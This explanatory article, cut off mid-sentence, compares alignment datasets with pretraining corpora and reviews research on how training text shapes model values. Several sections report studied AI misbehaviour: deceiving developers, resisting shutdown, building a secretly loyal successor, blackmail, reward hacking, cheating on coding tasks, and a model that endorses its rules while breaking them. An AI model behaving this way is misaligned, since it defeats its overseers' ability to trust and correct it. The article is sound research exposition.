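# Alignment datasets and pretraining corpora: how training data encodes human values and context-specific goals

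## What separates an alignment dataset from a pretraining corpus

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking a likely one. Its developers train it on two kinds of data. The pretraining corpus is an enormous collection of text, mostly written for other purposes, such as web pages and scientific papers, from which the model learns language and many facts. Alignment datasets are far smaller, and people select or write them to shape how the model behaves, such as which requests it refuses or when it stops to ask for permission.

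### The stages of training

Training runs in stages, and each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced.

1. Pretraining. The developer runs hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of ordinary text through the model, which learns to predict each token from the ones before it.
2. Midtraining. The same exercise continues on a smaller, chosen mix, often richer in mathematics, code and long documents. The result is a base model. It continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions, and it may follow one quiz question with another.
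3. Supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on demonstrations, which are examples of a request together with the response the developer wants.
4. Preference optimisation. The model trains on pairs of responses to the same request, with a label for the better one.
5. Reinforcement learning. The model produces its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For mathematics and code the scorer can be a program that checks the answer. For open-ended requests it is often a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's judgements to score responses.

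Developers call the last three stages post-training. Not every pipeline includes all three, and older pipelines used preference pairs only to train the reward model.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data for a whole pipeline of this kind: up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, 50 or 100 billion of long documents, and the post-training sets. Publishing all of this is unusual. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documentation of six model families from five companies and found little on how the developers chose prompts or filtered data. Exact dataset sizes therefore have to come from open models, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones.

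### What the next-token loss measures

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ (its internal numbers) to lower the next-token loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ this is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The loss is the sum, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next token. It falls as the model puts more probability on what the writer wrote, whether or not the writer was right.

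Suppose a corpus holds 100 forum posts that open with "I missed my evening tablet, so I", and 70 of them continue with "doubled" and 30 with "called". A model that matches those proportions has an average loss of 0.61 at that position (using natural logarithms). A model that gives "called" 99% and "doubled" 1%, which a cautious pharmacist might well prefer, has an average loss of 3.23. Training on this corpus pushes the second model towards the first.

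*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) calls the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. Pretraining still teaches a model something about values. Because the probabilities depend on the preceding text, the model learns that a hospital leaflet continues differently from a forum thread, and that novelists tend to treat poisoners as villains. But nothing in the corpus marks the leaflet as the one to imitate.

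### Value, goal and context

Take one question in three settings. Someone types: "What is the most of this painkiller that is safe tonight?"

In the first setting, a patient at home asks the question of a public chatbot, which has no record of the patient's weight, other medicines or earlier doses. In the second, a ward nurse asks it through a hospital's system, about a patient whose chart is open on the screen. In the third, the nurse asks an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that can place the order with the hospital pharmacy.

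A value is a standard for judging what is better or worse across many situations. For example, "Keep the patient from harm" and "Do not claim to know what you do not know" are values that apply in all three settings.

A context-specific goal is what a good response or action should achieve in one situation. The patient should learn the limit that applies to them, or that they must ask a pharmacist before taking more. The nurse should get a precise figure that agrees with the chart, without a lecture on the dangers of painkillers. The agent's order should go through only if it is the right order for the right patient, authorized by someone entitled to prescribe.

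Context determines which of these goals applies. It includes who is asking and about whom, what role they hold, what the model has permission to do, and how bad a mistake would be. The same one-line reply can be right for the nurse and reckless for the patient. The agent can word its reply perfectly and still cause serious harm, because the order, not the reply, leads to a dose. A training example that keeps only the question and a good answer leaves out most of what made the answer good.

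### The two kinds of data compared

| | Pretraining corpus | Alignment dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Mostly found text, which people wrote for other readers and other reasons | Text that people or models write for training, or that a developer picks out for the conduct in it |
| Selection | Filters for quality, duplicates and balance of topics | Choice of situations, and of the conduct to show in them |
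| Size | Hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens | From under a hundred examples to a few million |
| Unit of record | A document | A demonstration, a comparison, a graded response, or the log of an agent's actions |
| Training signal | The next token, at every position | The next token of an approved response, a preference between two responses, or a score |
| Claim behind a record | Someone wrote this | A model should respond or act like this, or should prefer this to that |

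The last row matters most. On the painkiller question, a corpus might contain the manufacturer's leaflet, a page of a nursing textbook, a thread in which someone boasts of tripling the dose, and a crime novel. The loss formula weights their tokens equally. A developer can give better sources more weight by repeating them, as Ettinger and colleagues did with text they rated highly, but even then a leaflet with an error is only one document among thousands.

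An error in an alignment record is worse than the same error in a pretraining document, because training treats the record's answer as the one to give. This weakness is central to the case for more work on data in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Research on training algorithms tends to assume that the recorded preferences are the true ones, and a well-designed algorithm can still fail when they are not.

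### How large each part is

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a family of models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text and midtraining used 50 billion. Fine-tuning used 2.15 million conversations from the Olmo 3 collection. It came to about 4 billion tokens over two passes, including multiple-choice quiz data replayed from midtraining. Pretraining therefore accounts for 90.3% of the roughly 554 billion tokens, midtraining for 9.0% and fine-tuning for 0.7%.

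The last stage, preference training, used 270,000 pairs. The team didn't report a token count for this stage, but each pair has two sequences, each capped at 2,048 tokens, so the data contained at most about 1.1 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the whole. The pipeline had no reinforcement learning stage.

The post-training counts can be checked against the itemised list in the Olmo 3 report:

| | Tice and colleagues, main text | Ettinger and colleagues, itemised |
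|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning conversations | 2.15 million | 2,152,112 |
| Safety conversations | 150,000 (7.0%) | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| Preference pairs | 270,000 | 259,922 |
| Safety pairs | 26,000 (9.6%) | 26,671 (10.3%) |

Three of the four rows agree apart from rounding or a few per cent, but the counts of safety conversations differ more. The figure of 150,000 for these is probably a slip, because Tice and colleagues reproduce the itemised list in their own appendix, where the three safety sources add up to 110,295. The same appendix gives the number of preference pairs once as 150,000 and once as 259,922. The itemised list's rows sum exactly to its printed totals, so its figures are safer to use.

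Based on those figures, safety conversations make up at most about 200 million tokens, or about one in every 2,700 tokens the model trained on, assuming they are of average length.

Most of the other fine-tuning conversations have little to do with values either. Mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other reasoning problems with checkable answers make up almost exactly half of the 2.15 million. Tice and colleagues describe the safety conversations as mostly about misuse, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous help, with little on what an AI system should do when it could itself deceive someone or gain power. A developer can therefore post-train a model on two million conversations that contain almost nothing relevant to the agent at the pharmacy.

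The ratio depends heavily on the base model. Four billion fine-tuning tokens would add less than 0.1% to Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion. But token counts are a poor measure of effort. The Olmo team spent about 9 of 56 days on post-training for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, largely because it ran each stage several times with different settings.

### From eighty answers to two million conversations

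In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI ran an early test of how little alignment data might suffice, described in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose eight categories of sensitive topic and wrote down the position a model should take on each. For example, the model should treat human beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards of it. They hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions in line with these positions, in 40 to 340 words each, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on the result. Raters who did not know which model had produced a text found the fine-tuned models closer to the stated positions, and the effect grew with model size.

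As a control, Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, which had the same distribution of lengths as the 80 answers but weren't chosen to express any position. These models' output was less toxic than the original models' but more toxic than that of the models trained on the 80 answers. So good prose reduced toxicity a little by itself, and prose written to express a position reduced it more. The comparison is imperfect because the snippets also lacked the question-and-answer format of the 80 answers and the test.

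A year later Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, built InstructGPT with a three-step method that most later work has followed or reacted to. Forty contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked the model's outputs. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts and the ranking set 33,000, and the team used another 31,000 unlabeled prompts for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

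*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), used separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two replies at every turn. In one task they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so their choices marked the better reply in the first dataset and the worse reply in the second. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, while training on a mixture worked for both. This is some evidence that a list of values does not settle what to do when the values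 conflict, and that the data has to include such conflicts.

In 2023, LIMA, a project led by researchers at Meta, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 curated examples, without preference data.

Counted in prompts, the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set is about 165 times the size of InstructGPT's. Models now write much of the data, a shift that Chalkidis traces across the field. In the largest part of Olmo 3's preference data, the "better" response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the "worse" one from a model with 0.6 billion, and nobody compares the two. These labels rely on the assumption that the larger model probably answered better, whereas InstructGPT's relied on a contractor's judgement. Olmo 3's data also includes roughly 229,000 logs of models using software tools, most of them simulated, which the early sets lacked.

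### Why format does not mark the boundary

In 2022 a reader could usually tell the two kinds of data apart by format, because pretraining data consisted of documents and alignment data consisted of prompts with responses. Now either kind of data can come in either format.

Tice and colleagues had models write nearly 15 million synthetic documents, about 11 billion tokens, in the form of research papers, news stories, textbook chapters and film plot summaries. Each document shows an AI system in a high-stakes situation, acting well in one set and badly in the other. The team found that mixing either set into pretraining and midtraining, at about 1% of tokens, shifted the models' later choices. At a glance, the documents look like ordinary web text, and the models trained on them with the ordinary next-token loss, but every document was written to shape behavior. Each model trained on 5.5 billion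 tokens of them, more than in all of its fine-tuning.

Instruction data can also be used before post-training. Ettinger and colleagues added it to midtraining so that the base model would already have seen prompts and responses. Conversely, found text can become alignment data without being rewritten. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset consists of comments that people posted on Reddit for each other. One comment counts as better than another if it had collected more votes without having been visible for longer.

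The training loss is no better for telling an alignment dataset from a pretraining corpus. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations generally minimises the same next-token loss as pretraining, and Tice and colleagues applied it to whole conversations, including the user's words.

The remaining criterion is purpose, meaning whether someone wrote or picked the record for the conduct it would teach. Some cases are hard to classify this way. For one of their models, Tice and colleagues removed the 9.3% of pretraining data that their word filter flagged as being about AI, and replaced it with more unflagged data. The resulting text wasn't written to teach a model how to behave, but they selected it with the model's behaviour in mind. It seems most sensible to regard the filtering as an alignment measure and the text as a pretraining corpus, since no single document in it sets out how the model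 should behave.

### Aligned with what?

The usual answer to whose purpose an alignment dataset serves is that it aligns a model "with human values", but there is a serious objection to this answer. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that "alignment" works as an empty signifier, a term from political theory for a word that everyone can rally around because it has no fixed content. Different projects can therefore all aim for an aligned model without meaning the same thing by it. Chalkidis more bluntly calls "value" a weasel word that often presents narrow commercial objectives as universal ones.

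The builders of the early alignment datasets largely acknowledged that their data reflected the values of particular people. Solaiman and Dennison wrote their positions from a United States perspective and denied that any universal standard exists. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, chiefly their contractors and researchers.

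The objection is right about the slogan, but it is weaker against a dataset whose makers describe it that narrowly. Kirk and colleagues propose two questions that would require such a description. The first is whether the dataset targets something broad, like "the better answer", or named traits. The second is whether its makers define the target in detailed guidelines, so that disagreement between raters counts as error, or leave the definition to the raters, so that disagreement is part of what the data records.

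A hospital that wanted training data for the painkiller question could give raters its written dosing policy and discard the labels that depart from it, or it could ask fifty nurses which answer they would rather receive and keep every vote. The first dataset would teach a model the hospital's rule, and the second would teach it how opinions vary among its nurses. A developer could describe a model trained on either dataset as aligned with human values.

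## What models learn about values from ordinary text

Pretraining gives a model expectations about how nurses, patients, pharmacists and AIs behave before the hospital fine-tunes the model on its dosing policy or its nurses' votes. Nobody chose these expectations; they come from the next-token loss, because a model can't predict what a character will do next without learning what such characters usually do.

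### Characters in the corpus

In a crime novel about a poisoning, a nurse might notice that a colleague has altered a patient's chart. To predict the next sentence well, a model needs some sense that a conscientious nurse would report the change, a frightened one might keep quiet, and the poisoner would look for someone to blame. A web-scale corpus contains a vast number of such characters, created by writers with widely differing views. The model can learn how each kind of character behaves instead of averaging them into one outlook, and the preceding text then determines which character's behavior it continues.

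"An AI" is one of these characters. The text about it includes product manuals, news stories, research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers, and stories about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When a developer opens a conversation with "You are an AI assistant", all of this text affects how the model continues. Models can also apply plain statements from one document in different settings, which researchers call out-of-context learning. If many articles report that AI systems hide their mistakes, a model may become more likely to hide a mistake when a prompt casts it as an AI, even though none of those articles appear in the prompt.

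Tice and colleagues call the result the alignment prior. They define it as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt asks it to act as a particular persona. Misaligned behaviour here means things like deceiving the developers or resisting shutdown. A simplified way to picture the prior is as a sum over the characters $c$ that the words "an AI" might call up in a situation $s$:

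$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{AI}, s) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{AI}, s)\, P(\text{misaligned} \mid c, s).$$

Suppose the words evoke a dutiful assistant 60% of the time and a scheming machine 40% of the time, and that the assistant misbehaves in 10% of cases and the machine in 90%. The prior probability of misbehavior is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 42%. New documents could lower it by making the assistant more likely to be evoked, or by making either character less likely to misbehave. Real models don't contain a tidy list of characters, but the calculation shows why a corpus can change a model's behavior even if no author argued for that behavior.

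The definition ties the prior to a persona, so one model can have several priors. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues trained a model on 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was an invented token. When they prompted the model to act as that character, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on unfiltered text.

### Changing only the text about AI

If most writing about AI shows it behaving badly, training on that writing might produce AI that behaves badly. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and they tested it by comparing four versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model:

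- one trained on web text as found;
- one trained on web text without most of its discussion of AI;
- one trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems act badly;
- one trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems act well.

The team filtered the data with a blocklist that flagged any document containing a term such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", or combining a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word such as "manipulates". The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The team preferred to remove too much rather than miss anything. Technical terms like "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers, so the filter removed a lot of dry technical writing along with documents about dangerous AI.

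The test consisted of 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote from texts on AI safety. Each one describes a situation and offers two actions, and the misaligned action would gain the AI something. In one, the AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own preferences. The team took 2,671 questions from blog posts, essays and podcasts, and generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind for every one of them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. These rates are for the base models, before any post-training:

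| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with alignment documents | 9% | 6% |

The alignment documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The misalignment documents added six points on the questions they matched and nothing elsewhere.

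A model that guessed between the two options would choose the misaligned one half the time, so guessing could explain scores of 45% and 51%, but not 9%. A model that favoured whichever option came first would also score near 50%, because the team asked every question in both orders, and the unfiltered model had the strongest bias of this kind. Its 45% is therefore weak evidence that ordinary web text makes a model lean towards bad conduct, and some of the gap between 45% and 31% may reflect how consistently the two models could answer.

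Similarity between the documents and the test might account for some of the effect. The alignment documents describe the same sorts of dilemma as the questions, and often explain why the AI turned down the tempting option. The team also tried 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Models trained on these stories, which came to 881 million tokens, did much worse on the same questions, as did models trained on the stories about the invented character. Perhaps too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, or perhaps a model this small can't apply the example of a kind AI character to a decision about its own successor. On personality questionnaires, training on the main alignment documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely changed broader traits such as extraversion, which also suggests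 a fairly narrow effect.

### Filtering, adding and labelling

Adding good examples did more than removing bad ones, and doing both brought the base model's misaligned choices on article questions down to 4%. Most of the extra gain from doing both disappeared after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model lacked relevant knowledge, because its training data contained almost no text about AI in high-stakes situations, and so no examples of an AI noticing a chance to deceive someone and declining it. The filtered model's personality scores fit this reading, since they were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's and higher on the undesirable traits.

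A developer can also keep the bad text and label it. Korbak and colleagues tried this in 2023, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using small models and simple targets such as avoiding toxic language. In their most successful method, an automatic scorer rated each passage and the team put a marker $m$, for "good" or "bad", in front of it. The model then minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid m, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

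In the earlier example of 100 forum posts about a missed evening tablet, 70 continue with "doubled" and 30 with "called". If a scorer marks the 70 as bad and the 30 as good, the model can use the markers to predict both groups almost perfectly. The developer then puts the "good" marker in front of every prompt and gets "called". The model retains information about what people do when they miss a tablet, and the marker separates that from what the developer wants. This works only if the scorer distinguishes the two groups. A scorer that detects rude words would give them both the same marker.

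Maini and colleagues (2025) paraphrased undesirable text to add context instead of deleting it. For example, a rewritten thread about tablets might include someone explaining why doubling the dose is dangerous. Tice and colleagues cite this work as further evidence that models are safer when their training data includes some properly framed examples of bad conduct than when it includes none.

### After post-training

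All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. The team also trained versions that received the synthetic documents late, either only during midtraining or only in the final billion tokens of training, after midtraining. Both late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, about a tenth of what the main models had. The rates below are for article questions. The last column shows the rates with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

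| Synthetic documents | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| None, filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned, final billion tokens | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
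| Misaligned, final billion tokens | 74% | 46% | 43% |

With the system prompt, the main alignment-document model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The effect of the corpus therefore persisted through post-training, although post-training made this model slightly worse without the prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this decline to the fine-tuning set's safety conversations, which focus on misuse by people.

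Late insertion matters to developers because they can try it on a base model they already have. The team concludes that adding documents only in midtraining captures most of the benefit. This holds with the system prompt, where it achieves about four-fifths of the reduction, but without the prompt it achieves only half. Adding the documents in the final billion tokens worked better.

One result for the misaligned documents remains unexplained. A model that saw them throughout training ended up better behaved than the unfiltered model, with a misalignment rate of 27% against 35%, while models that saw them late ended up worse. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But this model's misalignment rate had already dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before post-training began, while the share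 of misaligned documents stayed the same. The team found no obvious configuration error, but it could train only one model per condition, so it can't rule out chance.

The alignment documents also reduced capability somewhat. Average scores over seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were used throughout training, and to 47% when they were added only late in training. Scores on an easy science test and a test of physical common sense fell further, by 11 points each. Each setup was run only once, so it is unclear how much of this is noise.

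The gains from alignment documents look less special when compared with the results of newer models trained without them. Without a system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 chose the misaligned action 15% of the time and its predecessor, OLMo 2, did so 17% of the time, close to the 13% of the model trained on alignment documents. Both OLMo models also score far higher than that model on the capability tests. It seems plausible that better training in general brings much of the same improvement on questions like these, although Llama 2, an older and weaker model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 44% of the time.

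### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, posted in March 2026, describes an attempt to reproduce the effect with a reasoning model similar to o4-mini, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers took a pretrained model of that size and trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and a second copy on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question-answering, but no safety training, so that nothing else would push the models towards good conduct.

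The team used tests that were less and less closely related to the documents. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original experiment and all three scored much better. The gaps narrowed on the textbook questions.

OpenAI then ran seven chat evaluations, including tests of compliance with its model specification, deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic, and blackmail in a scenario designed to elicit it. The aligned and misaligned documents had similar effects on five of them. The model trained on misaligned documents did better on one of the other two, which covered difficult trade-offs in human well-being. Models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may make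 the topic more salient to a model, whether the AI they describe behaves well or badly.

The last group of evaluations was agentic. Some gave the model chances to break rules secretly, and others gave it coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The three models did not differ significantly on average across these evaluations.

### Why the two tests came out differently

Both teams found an effect in the same direction on the same questions, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Tice and colleagues ran no agentic tests because their models were too weak, so the disagreement is about what the multiple-choice result predicts. Several differences between the experiments could matter.

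One possible explanation for the difference is the quantity of data. The main models in the first experiment trained on about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, sixteen times as many as OpenAI used. But the late versions had large effects with 500 million tokens, so quantity can't fully explain the difference unless larger models need much more data.

Another is the absence of safety training at OpenAI. A prior towards good conduct might depend on some later training, though the researchers acknowledge that safety training could equally have interfered with the effect.

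Reinforcement learning is a third candidate, and Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on it in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. One set of midtraining documents described dispatchers who follow a fairness charter, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit by picking the cheapest crew. The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives lead to different choices. A 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time, so the documents largely determined how the models generalised from the ambiguous examples.

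With a smaller model, the team replaced the examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. The charter documents' uplift over a control was 34% with examples and 8% with reinforcement learning. When the model could reason before choosing, which is closer to OpenAI's setup, reinforcement learning shrank the uplift only slightly. The model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it, and then picked the profitable crew anyway. As Baines and colleagues note, researchers at Anthropic have reported that documents about their model's constitution had effects that lasted through reinforcement learning, so the fading isn't inevitable.

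The best explanation seems to be that the other tests had too little in common with the training documents. OpenAI's three models went through identical reinforcement learning before every test, and the gap between them survived on the questions that resembled the documents. If reinforcement learning had simply erased the effect, the gap should have disappeared there too. The documents apparently gave the model expectations about dilemmas in which an AI chooses between two clearly labelled options, rather than a disposition that also shows up during a coding task. The models' higher scores overall also left less room for improvement than a 6.9-billion-parameter model offers.

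### Do models drift back?

One argument for acting during pretraining is that later changes may not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have "elasticity", a tendency to keep the distribution they learned in pretraining and to return to it when further training disturbs them. Their theory treats a model as a compressor of all its training data. When new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

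$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathcal{D}_i}) \approx \text{constant}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the change in how far the model's distribution is from that dataset's. With 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 4 billion of fine-tuning, the fit to the fine-tuning data would worsen about 125 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes that the data has a particular statistical shape and that the model compresses all the datasets jointly. Developers instead train on them one after another, so the figure of 125 is only illustrative.

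The experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters. In one, the team saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the outputs of later ones. Training a later copy on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. This is consistent with elasticity, but a later copy has already passed through the earlier state, so the result may show only that a model returns easily to a state it was recently in.

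In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers lost their safety faster. The initial drop in safety was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Both experiments pushed the model in the opposite direction to its earlier fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues tested whether harmless training also makes models drift back toward their base-model behavior, by fine-tuning theirs on a further 728 million tokens of quiz questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. These results suggest that a small amount of opposing data can undo alignment, but that unrelated training does not necessarily do so.

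A good prior does not protect a model from opposing data either. When the team fine-tuned its four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all of them became broadly misaligned and gave extreme answers on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and the alignment documents did not reduce it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites elasticity as a reason to instil values before post-training, since later fine-tuning erases fine-tuned behaviour faster than pretrained behaviour. But the emergent misalignment result shows that instilling values early does not always protect a model from harmful fine-tuning.

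Associations sometimes survive a developer's attempt to remove them. Models that learn reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task, can become broadly misaligned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by adding midtraining documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They hoped that a model that thought hacking was harmless would not generalise from it to worse conduct. After midtraining, the models did describe hacking favourably, but they still became strongly misaligned once reinforcement learning had taught them to hack. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was fine did prevent the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can steer later learning when they insert a new association, but are less effective at overriding one that the model already has.

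### When later data overrides the corpus

A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can change the political opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, during post-training. Another model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

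WildChat is a collection of real conversations with a chatbot that often avoided taking sides. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on it raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the shift coming in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. These shifts match the training data, in which 72% of WildChat's answers on immigration were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. People built both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

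Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances much less, largely because the preferred and rejected responses usually took the same stance. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. Their results show that fine-tuning data that happens to cover a topic can quickly replace a model's starting position. They did not study pretraining, so they can't say how much of that position came from the corpus.

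This may be why the effect of the alignment documents in the 6.9-billion-parameter models survived post-training. The safety part of the fine-tuning data focused on misuse, so little in it competed with the documents. Baines and colleagues tested this kind of competition directly by replacing 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous dispatch examples (2%) with examples that favoured the other motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the model trained on charter documents, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the model trained on profit documents.

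The documents helped a little with rules that the examples left out. When the examples followed the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses, the large model obeyed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. These are single runs in a simple invented world, and the researchers expect that AI companies have better recipes. A hospital that relied on synthetic documents to make its pharmacy agent careful about authorisation would still have reason to search its fine-tuning data for logs in which an agent skips the check. Asking the agent about its principles might not reveal the problem, because in the dispatch experiment the model that had switched to profit still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed it.

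## Demonstrations and comparisons, and what they leave out

The dispatch examples that overrode the charter documents were demonstrations. Demonstrations and comparisons of two responses are the two oldest formats for alignment data. The people who write demonstrations or compare responses have a reader in mind and reasons for their choices, but the data normally includes neither.

### What a demonstration stores

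A contractor sees a prompt, such as the question about how much painkiller is safe tonight, and types the response that a good model should give. The developer stores the prompt $x$ and the $n$ tokens of the response $y$, and fine-tunes the model to lower

$$L_{\text{demo}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This is the pretraining loss, except that it is usually summed over only the response. It depends only on the probability the model gave to the words the contractor typed. Suppose the contractor wrote "ask your pharmacist", and two models each give "pharmacist" a probability of 60%. The first model puts the remaining 40% on "doctor", and the second puts it on "neighbour". Both have a loss of 0.51 on that word, because one good answer carries no information about which departures from it would be harmless.

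Contractors also write for different readers. If 60 out of 100 answer the painkiller question as if for a patient and 40 as if for a nurse, and the prompt doesn't show who is asking, training pushes the model to reproduce that split whoever asks, as it did with the forum posts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a related reason to go beyond imitation. A developer may want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. They add that comparisons of answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

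### From a click to a score

For a comparison, the annotator sees a prompt and two responses, usually both from a model, and clicks on the better one. The developer stores the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$.

To train on such clicks, the developer needs a formula that connects them with quality. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a hidden reward $r$. The probability that response A beats response B is then the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards:

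$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}.$$

When the rewards are equal, A wins half the time. When A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 2, A wins 88% of the time.

A reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The developer trains it to lower

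$$L_{\text{reward}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all the pairs. If it scores the preferred response at 1.5 and the rejected one at 0.5, the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero, and a high one can belong to the less dreadful of two dreadful answers.

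Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

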